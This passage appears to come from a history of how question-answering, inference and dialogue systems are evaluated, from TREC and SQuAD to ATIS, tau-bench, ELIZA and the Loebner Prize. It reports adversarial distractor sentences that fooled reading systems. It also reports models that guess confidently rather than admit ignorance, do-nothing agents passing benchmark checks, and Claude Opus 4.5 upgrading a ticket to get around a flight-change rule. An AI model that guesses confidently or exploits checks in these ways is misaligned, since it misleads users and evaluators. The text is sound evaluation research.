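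Tennant found the same problem in PLANES, a program that answered questions about aircraft records. It could answer "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970" but not "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May", because its rules took "perform" to mean maintenance. A reader who saw only the successful question would have expected the other one to work too. Yet of 42 papers on language processing at a leading artificial intelligence conference in 1977, only four described any attempt at evaluation beyond a few successful examples.

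Tests with users could mislead as well. The evaluators of LADDER, a program for naval databases, recruited 13 people and gave them 90 minutes of training, including lessons on the wording the program accepted. Two still made little or no progress, and the evaluators left them out of the analysis. Tennant rightly objected, since a navy thinking of buying LADDER would have wanted to know how many of its officers would be unable to use it.

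### The TREC contests

In 1999 NIST added question answering to TREC, its annual contest for search systems. The systems had to find answers in about half a million documents, mostly news articles, instead of in a prepared table. Each team received about 200 factual questions. For each question, the team's system returned up to five short passages, most likely first, and named the document each came from. Human assessors read the passages and decided which answered the question.

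The organisers scored the results by *mean reciprocal rank*. A question earns 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or 0 if none of the five is correct, and the system's score is the average over all questions. Suppose a system answers three questions. Its first correct answer is at rank 1 for one question and at rank 3 for another, and it misses the last one altogether. Its score is

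(1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

This scoring method suits a user who will read down a short list better than one who reads only the top answer. A system that always ranks the correct answer second scores 0.5, and so does one that ranks it first for half the questions and misses the rest, but only the latter would help a user who reads only the top answer.

The best systems answered about 70 per cent of the questions in 1999 and about 65 per cent in 2000. In *The TREC Question Answering Track* (2001), Ellen Voorhees of NIST still calls this a very significant improvement, because the 2000 questions came from real users and were considerably harder than the 1999 questions, which the organisers had constructed for the contest. She is probably right, but the two percentages can't show it because both the systems and the questions had changed.

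Until then every question had an answer somewhere in the collection. In 2001 the organisers included some that had none, and gave credit to a system that reported this. In 2002 they allowed only one answer per question and had each system sort its answers from most to least confident. For *Q* questions the score was

(1/*Q*) × Σ (number correct among the first *i* answers) / *i*,

where *i* runs from 1 to *Q*. Take a system that gets two of three questions right. If it puts the wrong answer last, it scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.89. If it puts the wrong answer first, it scores (0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39. The score thus rewarded a system for separating its good answers from its doubtful ones. It did not reward silence, because a wild guess at the bottom of the list cost no more than a blank.

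### SQuAD and its two scores

A few hundred questions a year were enough for a contest but far too few to train a neural network. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) provided 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. A system received a paragraph and a question and had to pick out the stretch of text that answered the question.

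Because the answer was always a piece of the paragraph, a program could do the scoring. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit. It combines *precision*, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with *recall*, the share of the reference's words that are in the system's answer:

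F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has four words, not counting "the", and the answer includes two of them, so recall is 1/2. F1 is 0.67, and exact match is 0. Each test question had at least three reference answers, and the scorer used whichever gave the highest F1.

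Partial credit seems fair here, because people also disagreed about where an answer should begin and end. But F1, like word error rate, gives every word equal weight. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and a system answers "19 October 1521", two of the three words match, so the wrong date also gets 0.67.

Rajpurkar's team built a statistical model with an F1 score of 51.0. They estimated human performance at 86.8 by scoring one crowd worker's answers against the others'. Within four months a neural network had reached 70.3. By November 2016 the best published model had reached 77.8, according to *NewsQA* (2016), and by the following July the best system had reached 84.7. Estimates of human performance also changed. The NewsQA team used another method and got 80.7, while SQuAD's own later figure was 91.2, so whether machines had overtaken people depended partly on how human performance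 was measured.

### Distractor sentences

A system could get many of these questions right without reading the paragraph carefully. If the question begins with "who" and mentions a Super Bowl, the answer is likely to be a person's name near the words "Super Bowl", and in most paragraphs only one name fits.

To find out whether systems relied on such matching, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. They produced it in four steps:

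1. A program changed the main words of the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer.

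This gave up to five versions of the sentence. In the harsher test, Jia and Liang tried every version on a system and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In the milder test, they picked a version at random. They ran both tests on sixteen published systems, using 1,000 SQuAD questions, and gave the same material to people.

| Average F1 | Original paragraph | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
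|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random distractor gives the fairer comparison between people and systems, because the harsher test gave people up to five chances to make a careless mistake and counted only their worst attempt. With a random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost nearly 29. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added that Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

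The experiment showed that the systems' scores depended on a regularity in SQuAD, where a sentence resembling the question usually contains the answer. The ordinary test questions had the same regularity, so this dependence could not be detected from the ordinary score. The experiment did not show that the systems had learned nothing, since they still got many answers right.

### Answering without the premise

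Researchers found an even simpler shortcut in *natural language inference*. In this task a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For the dataset SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The workers wrote:

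- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment);
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral);
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0 per cent on SNLI, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label.

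The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption quickly, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For entailed sentences they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", and for neutral sentences they added a reason or purpose. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

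The researchers then divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the classifier had got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three strong inference systems scored 86.5 per cent on all of SNLI, 93.4 per cent on the easy examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such systems rely heavily on the clues. This is reasonable, though the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too. The system must also have been using the premise, because 72.7 per cent is far above chance on examples where the obvious clues point the wrong way.

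Removing the clues is harder than finding them. If dataset builders delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailments and neutral sentences and becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan's team suggest balancing such words across the labels, or warning workers as they write if they repeat a common trick.

### Rules based on shared words

A system that uses both sentences can still rely on a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems predicted entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge." Training on MultiNLI did little to correct the rule, because 2,158 training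 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it.

HANS tests whether systems rely on the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. Its 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, cover this rule and two narrower versions of it, and the rule is right for half of them. Four systems trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on HANS when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, most of their scores were below 10 per cent, although guessing would have given 50. One of the four was BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, which got about 84 per cent on MultiNLI's ordinary test. On the HANS pairs without entailment, BERT did best on those that tested the broadest version of the rule, but it still got 0 per cent on those that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw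 the doctor."

People found HANS fairly hard too. Online workers scored 76 per cent, and three linguists averaged 97. But the workers scored about the same on both kinds of pair, 75 per cent on entailments and 77 on non-entailments, so they were not following the rule.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data and retrained the systems. BERT now did very well on HANS, while its score on the ordinary test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. On the ordinary test alone, the two versions would have looked practically the same.

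The added data fixed only part of the problem. In another run, the researchers left some types of sentence out of it. BERT then scored 0 per cent on pairs like "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", where the first sentence entails the second. The added data had included many passive premises that did not entail the second sentence and none that did, so BERT had probably learned a new, false rule that a passive premise never entails anything.

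These figures describe systems from 2016 to 2019, most of which had learned their task from a single dataset. They don't show how a general model from 2026 would do on the same sentences. The flaws in the data remain, however. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not", "nobody" and "never" among the clues to contradiction in SNLI, and gives less weight in training to examples that a model can easily label without seeing the premise. This raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. The small gain doesn't show that the method failed, because SNLI's test examples contain the same clues, and a system can still score well by using them.

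Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examined inference data written by three language models and found that classifiers could do well without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on sentences written by people, so the models may produce similar patterns. Developers who use a language model to write test questions can easily check for such shortcuts by running a simple classifier on the questions with the essential part removed.

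### Guesses and "I don't know"

In SQuAD's first version, every paragraph contained the answer, so a system had no reason to leave a question blank. The second version added 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021). A system got full credit for leaving those blank but none for leaving an answerable question blank. Like the 2001 TREC contest, SQuAD rewarded a system for detecting that the text lacked an answer, but not for detecting that its own answer was probably wrong.

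This matters more for language models that answer from what they learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has hardly seen. They expect a newly pretrained model to make up at least 20 per cent of birthdays if 20 per cent of those in its training text occur only once.

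Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses at all 40, gets four right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

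*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, covering areas including expert knowledge, mathematics and programming, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai's team think a few extra tests for made-up answers will not outweigh these, and want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

One way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and a guess has probability *p* of being right, the guess gains *p* points and loses *c* × (1 − *p*) on average, so it raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75 per cent. Model A would still score 60 under a one-point penalty, and Model B would drop to 28. DARPA's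 ATIS contests used this idea in the early 1990s, counting a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scoring is the main reason models still guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives another cause. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and developers train models on those ratings. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how the model is used. A programmer loses a minute to a wrong line of code that fails at once, but a wrong dose of a medicine could kill a patient.

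The wording of an answer seldom shows users that it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0 per cent), but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2 per cent of the time. The researchers also left out information that the models needed to tell who or what a question was about. Sometimes the models asked for clarification. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, and they first stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers.

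Evaluators can also report guessing separately from accuracy. They can take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Model A's rate is zero, because it declined all 40 questions it could not answer. Model B's is 100 per cent, because all 36 of its failures were wrong answers. Readers need to look at accuracy as well, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also misses lucky guesses, such as Model B's four, because they count as correct.

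## Testing dialogue systems that carry out a task

Every system in a question-answering contest can receive the same questions, because its answer to one doesn't affect the next. In a conversation, each reply affects what the user says next. Suppose a caller asks for flights to Boston. If the system asks which day, the caller will name a day. If it lists forty flights, the caller may ask for the cheapest, and if it lists flights to Austin, the caller will probably repeat the request. A recording contains only one of these conversations. If an evaluator plays the caller's recorded remarks to another system, they may answer questions that system never asked or correct mistakes it never made.

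Developers have a similar problem before they build a system. To design it, they need to know how people will talk to it, but nobody can record those conversations until it exists.

### A hidden person plays the machine

Researchers avoided this problem with the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a hidden person, the wizard, does some or all of the machine's work while the user believes the system is automatic. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg argue that developers need such studies because conversation with a machine has its own qualities, so general findings about how people talk to each other are not enough.

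DARPA's speech programme used the method to collect material for ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, a task it introduced in 1990. Users asked about flights, fares and ground transport, and the system looked up the answers in a database taken from a real airline guide. ATIS followed DARPA's common task method, and NIST did the scoring. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues describe in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus* how two wizards handled each request in the earliest recordings. One quickly typed what the user had said, and the other turned it into a database query using a menu program.

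Users had a problem to solve, such as planning a three-day trip to job interviews in two cities. In one log, a user asked for flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on Wednesday morning of the following week. The wizard entered "pit to boston wednesday morning", and a table of three flights came back 24 seconds after the request. The wizards had to limit themselves to what a machine might do, because users who noticed human intelligence would have started talking the way they talk to a person.

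From 1991, five organisations shared the data collection, and each did it differently. AT&T's system gave only spoken replies, as if over the telephone, while the others displayed tables on a screen. At BBN, the wizard could leave the speech recogniser's mistakes uncorrected, which may have encouraged people to speak more clearly. SRI used no wizard. By the last round of collection, machines did nearly all the work. Dahl, Bates and colleagues, in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, note that this was cheaper and more realistic, but that users sometimes repeated a request over and over because the system kept failing.

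In *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz compared three such studies and found that the wizards' behaviour varied significantly, which could have influenced the users' experience. The method is therefore better for finding out what people will say than for predicting how much they will like the finished system.

### Scoring the answers in ATIS

Researchers had no agreed way to write down the meaning of a request, so the organisers compared database answers instead. Annotators first sorted the recorded remarks into those that made sense alone, those that depended on an earlier remark, and those that nobody could score. One user left a question about a flight unfinished, then asked, "are there meals on that flight". The unfinished question had no answer, so nobody could score the question about meals either.

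For each remaining remark, the annotators prepared two reference answers. For "show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on september fourth in the morning", the *minimal* answer was the identifying numbers of three flights. The *maximal* answer added every detail relevant to the request, including airlines, times, dates and airport codes. A correct answer had to contain everything in the minimal answer and nothing outside the maximal one. The organisers added the upper limit because a system could otherwise get credit by printing every fact it had about a flight, without working out which of those facts the user wanted.

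The participants also had to agree on what vague words meant. They ruled, for example, that a snack counts as a meal and that "between X and Y" means from X to Y. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues report in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* that about ten pages of such rules were enough for some 10,000 remarks. This worked because the subject was narrow. Even so, 328 of the 1,002 remarks in the November 1992 test could not be scored, including more than half of those from AT&T.

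From 1991 to 1992, the main score counted a wrong answer twice and a missing answer once:

weighted error = (percentage unanswered) + 2 × (percentage wrong).

A lower score is better. The table compares two invented systems on 100 requests, with the plain error rate alongside.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Weighted error | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
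| System B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 30 |

The more cautious System B has the lower weighted error, although it answers fewer requests correctly. Developers could build in this caution. One program calculated how much of the user's sentence its interpretation covered, and gave no answer if the share was below an adjustable threshold.

The organisers had chosen the factor of two because they believed that a wrong answer might be worse than none in some applications. A later experiment measured the effect of wrong answers on users of one system. Users noticed the errors before their next request 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise lost several turns before recovering. The researchers estimated from this that an error should count only 1.25 times as much as a missing answer. With that factor, System A, the bolder system, would win with a lower score of 25 against 31.25 for System B. System B wins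 only if the factor is above 1.67. In December 1993 the organisers dropped the weighting and reported the plain error rate.

### What the recordings could not test

Hirschman's group acknowledged this method's weaknesses. A system that mistook "Tuesday" for "Wednesday" could still get full credit if the same flights left every day, although a user who saw the wrong day on the screen would reasonably distrust the answer. The score also did not include how long the user had to wait. Most seriously, a system that asked the user a question got that item wrong, because only a database answer counted as correct. Several teams' demonstration systems began to differ from the versions they entered in the tests.

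This rule would have penalised the systems that soon succeeded commercially, because ATIS would have scored each question they asked as an error. Pieraccini and Lubensky describe how two new companies, SpeechWorks and Nuance, began in the mid-1990s to sell telephone systems that asked the caller one simple question after another. Callers mainly wanted to finish quickly and cared little whether they could speak freely.

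In October 1992 the organisers tried a test with live users. Each of five teams had eight people solve four travel problems with its system. The teams recorded how long each problem took, asked users how satisfied they were, and had human judges review the logs. The judges could approve a sensible question or give partial credit, and any two of them agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

Comparing the systems was harder. Each team had recruited its own users, so a good result could have come from quicker users instead of a better system. Some people didn't solve the problem or didn't follow the instructions. Even a count of remarks was ambiguous, because a user who made many requests might have been frustrated or happily testing the system's limits. The organisers concluded that reliable results would probably require the same people to try several systems, and they did not develop the test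 much further.

### ATIS near its ceiling

DARPA's ATIS programme ended in 1994, but researchers went on using its data for a narrower task called *slot filling*. In "American airlines leaving Phoenix", for instance, a program has to label "American airlines" as an airline and "Phoenix" as the departure city. Researchers used only the text and trained their programs on questions that made sense on their own, so ATIS largely stopped being a test of dialogue.

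By 2010, programs had error rates below 5 per cent on the ATIS data. Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck (2010), in *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?*, still thought the data was useful. Béchet and Raymond (2018), in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding*, asked whether researchers could still learn anything from the remaining errors, and traced roughly half of them to mistakes in the reference labels.

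Niu and Penn (2019), in *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, found that 2.3 per cent of the labels in the test set were wrong, while the best programs had reported error rates between 1.2 and 6 per cent. Seven test questions read "What is UNK?" or "What is a UNK?", where UNK had replaced a rare word, so nobody could label the missing word correctly except by luck.

Niu and Penn also tested five neural networks on questions with swapped names. Toronto, for example, appears in ATIS as a departure city and a destination but never as a stopover, so they used it as a stopover. The network with the best score on the original test, an F1 of 95.0, dropped to 84.3. Niu and Penn conclude that the networks had learned facts about particular names instead of how the sentences worked. The evidence is strong for the top-scoring network, but the other four lost only 0.6 to 2.9 points.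 On the original test, the top-scoring network had led the next one by 0.15 points. *Benchmarking benchmarks*, a follow-up by Béchet and Raymond, warns that differences between systems on such data are often too small to be statistically significant.

### PARADISE: success, cost and satisfaction

Measurements from live tests may conflict. In an Italian study of train enquiries, one system checked every detail with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" Another included the check in its next question, such as "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" The first system succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers could not tell which difference mattered more.

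In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* to score a dialogue system by combining a measure of task success with measures of the dialogue's efficiency and quality, using weights chosen to predict users' satisfaction ratings.

To measure success, the evaluator lists the facts that the user and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city, the arrival city and the time of day. Each user gets a problem with known answers, and the evaluator checks which facts came through correctly by the end, however the conversation went. Some facts are easier to get right by chance than others, so the method uses kappa, the correction for luck that evaluators also apply to model judges. If four departure cities are equally common, chance agreement with the correct answers is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25. Suppose the right city came through in 80 per cent of conversations. Then

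κ = (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

For a choice between morning and evening, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 80 per cent gives a κ of only 0.60.

Costs are anything that the system should keep low, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. The full formula is

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ),

where each *c*ᵢ is a cost and α and the *w*ᵢ are weights. N puts the measurements on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. To find the weights, the evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction and then uses linear regression, which calculates the weights that best predict those ratings.

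Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 users. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Length was excluded because it was strongly correlated with the number of repairs. System A had the higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but needed 27 repair utterances per conversation, compared with 10 for System B. System B therefore scored higher overall, 0.44 to −0.44, though with so few users the difference was not quite statistically significant.

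The method's main attraction is that once evaluators have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the logs without asking more users. But this depends on the weights holding for other systems and other people. Walker's team warned against assuming this and tested it in a follow-up study with 544 conversations. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, give the results as R², the share of the variation in users' ratings that the formula explains. Weights fitted to most of the data explained 50 per cent of the variation in the rest. Weights from an email system explained 55 per cent for a train timetable system but 36 per cent for a voice-dialling system. Weights fitted to novices explained only 4 per cent of the variation among experienced users of the dialling system.

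An evaluator can reuse the weights for similar users with some confidence, but needs new ratings when the users change, including when novices get used to a system. Kappa is also the same whether the system offers a slow train or an express, if both fit the request.

*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now mostly use PARADISE as a baseline for newer methods. The idea of predicting human ratings from measurable features has lasted longer. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, connect this idea with the models that predict ratings in chatbot training. Their own regression models matched human scores well on conversations like those used in training, but less well on the final test, where the human scores covered different ranges. This problem is much like the one with novices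 and experts.

### Programs that play the user

A simulated user can respond to whatever a system says and can hold thousands of conversations. In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed one that chose each action at random, with probabilities that depended on the system's last action, so it could ask for Boston and then, two turns later, for Denver.

The *agenda-based* simulator of 2007 avoided this by giving each simulated user a fixed goal hidden from the system, such as finding an Italian restaurant near the museum and getting its phone number. The simulator turned this goal into a stack of actions and worked through them. If the system offered an Indian restaurant, the simulator put a correction on top of the stack. A system trained with this simulator later completed 90.6 per cent of its tasks in 160 conversations with people. But the simulator exchanged codes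 such as inform(food = Italian) instead of sentences, so it could not test whether a system could interpret ordinary wording. By 2018, neural simulators could write sentences and change their goals partway through a conversation.

Deriu and colleagues describe a study that directly compared simulated and real users. Researchers had older and younger people operate two versions of a smart-home system, and simulated both groups. The simulation led to the same conclusions as the real tests about which group gave higher ratings and which version the older group disliked. However, it did not always reproduce the actual figures, and it predicted users' next actions poorly. On this evidence, simulated users are more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating how often either will succeed with the public. Elizabeth and colleagues still see a significant gap between tests with simulated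 users and tests with real ones.

### Tau-bench and repeated attempts

Language models made it much easier to simulate a customer who writes ordinary English. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra used one to play the customer in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an online shop or an airline. The simulated customer follows instructions that the agent cannot see. The instructions might describe a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for a quieter one, or get a refund if none is in stock. The agent has a document with the company's rules, and tools for reading and changing the company's database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

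Like PARADISE, tau-bench lets the agent reach the result in any way that works, so it can ask questions without losing credit. But tau-bench has no equivalent of PARADISE's costs, so an agent that makes the customer answer thirty questions gets the same score as one that asks two, if both succeed. A pass or fail also gives developers little information about what went wrong. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 250 sources and found that current measures of task completion generally lack a detailed analysis of failures.

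Yao's team also had agents attempt each task several times, because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer. Their measure, written pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. Programming tests often report the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds, which for the same agent and eight attempts would be over 99.999 per cent. That figure is useful if somebody can check the attempts and keep the best one, but an airline's agent gets only one attempt at cancelling a customer's booking.

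An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 80 per cent, but its pass^8 is 80 per cent rather than 17. Its developers would know which tasks to work on, whereas the other agent's developers would have to deal with occasional failures on every task. Because the average does not determine pass^k, evaluators have to run every task repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its estimated pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

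GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks on all eight attempts. Scores then rose quickly. A 2025 successor, tau²-bench, added technical support tasks for mobile phones, in which the simulated customer also has tools and must, for example, change a setting when the agent asks. By the end of that year, leading models completed about 98 per cent of the phone tasks on a single attempt. Scores this high barely separate the models, but repeated attempts are still informative, because a model with a 98 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed on all eight only 85 per cent of the time.

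The test itself causes some of the failures and some of the successes. The simulated customer may leave out a detail from its instructions or end the conversation too early, and the agent then fails even though it made no mistake. The database check can also pass an agent that does nothing. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38 per cent of tau-bench's airline tasks. In many of those tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

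The opposite error occurs when an agent finds a solution that the task's designers did not expect. Anthropic described a case when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A simulated customer wanted to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules did not allow this, so the expected result was a refusal. But the rules did allow the customer to upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed. The model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

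## Judging open conversation by human impression

A program can check whether a customer-service agent changed the right booking, but a conversation about a film or a family quarrel has no intended result to check. Evaluators of such open conversations have mostly relied on the impressions of people who took part in them or read them. These impressions are easy to collect, but they depend on what people expect as well as on what the system does.

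### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA, the pattern-matching program of the mid-1960s, is the classic case. Weizenbaum (1966) shows how one of its rules handles the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The program looks for keywords and finds "you". One pattern listed under that keyword matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program cuts it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule puts the third part between "What makes you think I" and "you", so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". Given "It seems that you grobble me", it would print "What makes you think I grobble you". If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a neutral remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

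Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they saw in ELIZA.

Weizenbaum was unprepared for how people reacted to ELIZA. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the best-known reaction, that of his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. According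 to Asia Times, he was shocked that practising psychiatrists thought the program could grow into nearly automatic therapy. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The lesson for evaluators is that a program can deeply impress a user without having any information about the subject. The famous printed conversation with ELIZA is also weak evidence, because the Eliza Archaeology project found differing versions of it in the archives and signs that somebody had tidied the text before publication.

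### Turing's game and PARRY

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that deliberately relied on human impressions. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, on any subject, and tries to tell which is which. Turing reasoned that if judges cannot tell them apart, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. He predicted that by 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes (Shieber, 1994, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*).

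The first controlled experiment on this model used PARRY, a program by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY classified each remark from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and raised or lowered three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust. It then chose a reply from prepared lists. If the interviewer had been insulting and "anger" was high, it might print "Do you know what you are doing?"

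Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They then asked 100 computer scientists, in case experts on programs would do better, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, but with only 41 replies from psychiatrists, the true share of them who could pick out the program might have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent.

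The test was much easier for PARRY than Turing's game. The judges could only read the interviews, and the interviewers had no reason to ask the kind of question that exposes a program. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter on the PARRY experiments, reports that an assistant retyped interviewers' messages to PARRY when they contained spelling mistakes. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that in an ideal test the judges would conduct the interviews themselves, and that PARRY would fail such a test.

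The choice of patient helped as well, because people expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and change the subject. Weizenbaum made fun of this by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never responded, so it could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual contest based on Turing's game and put up the prize money. The first contest took place in Boston in November 1991. The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. They expected every program to fail the full test, so they limited each contestant to a single topic and required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". After equipment failures, six programs and two people took part. Judges spent about seven minutes with each, ranked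 all eight from least to most human, and then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

Five of the ten judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Three classed one of the two people, Cynthia Clay, as a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and one judge thought no human would know so much about it.

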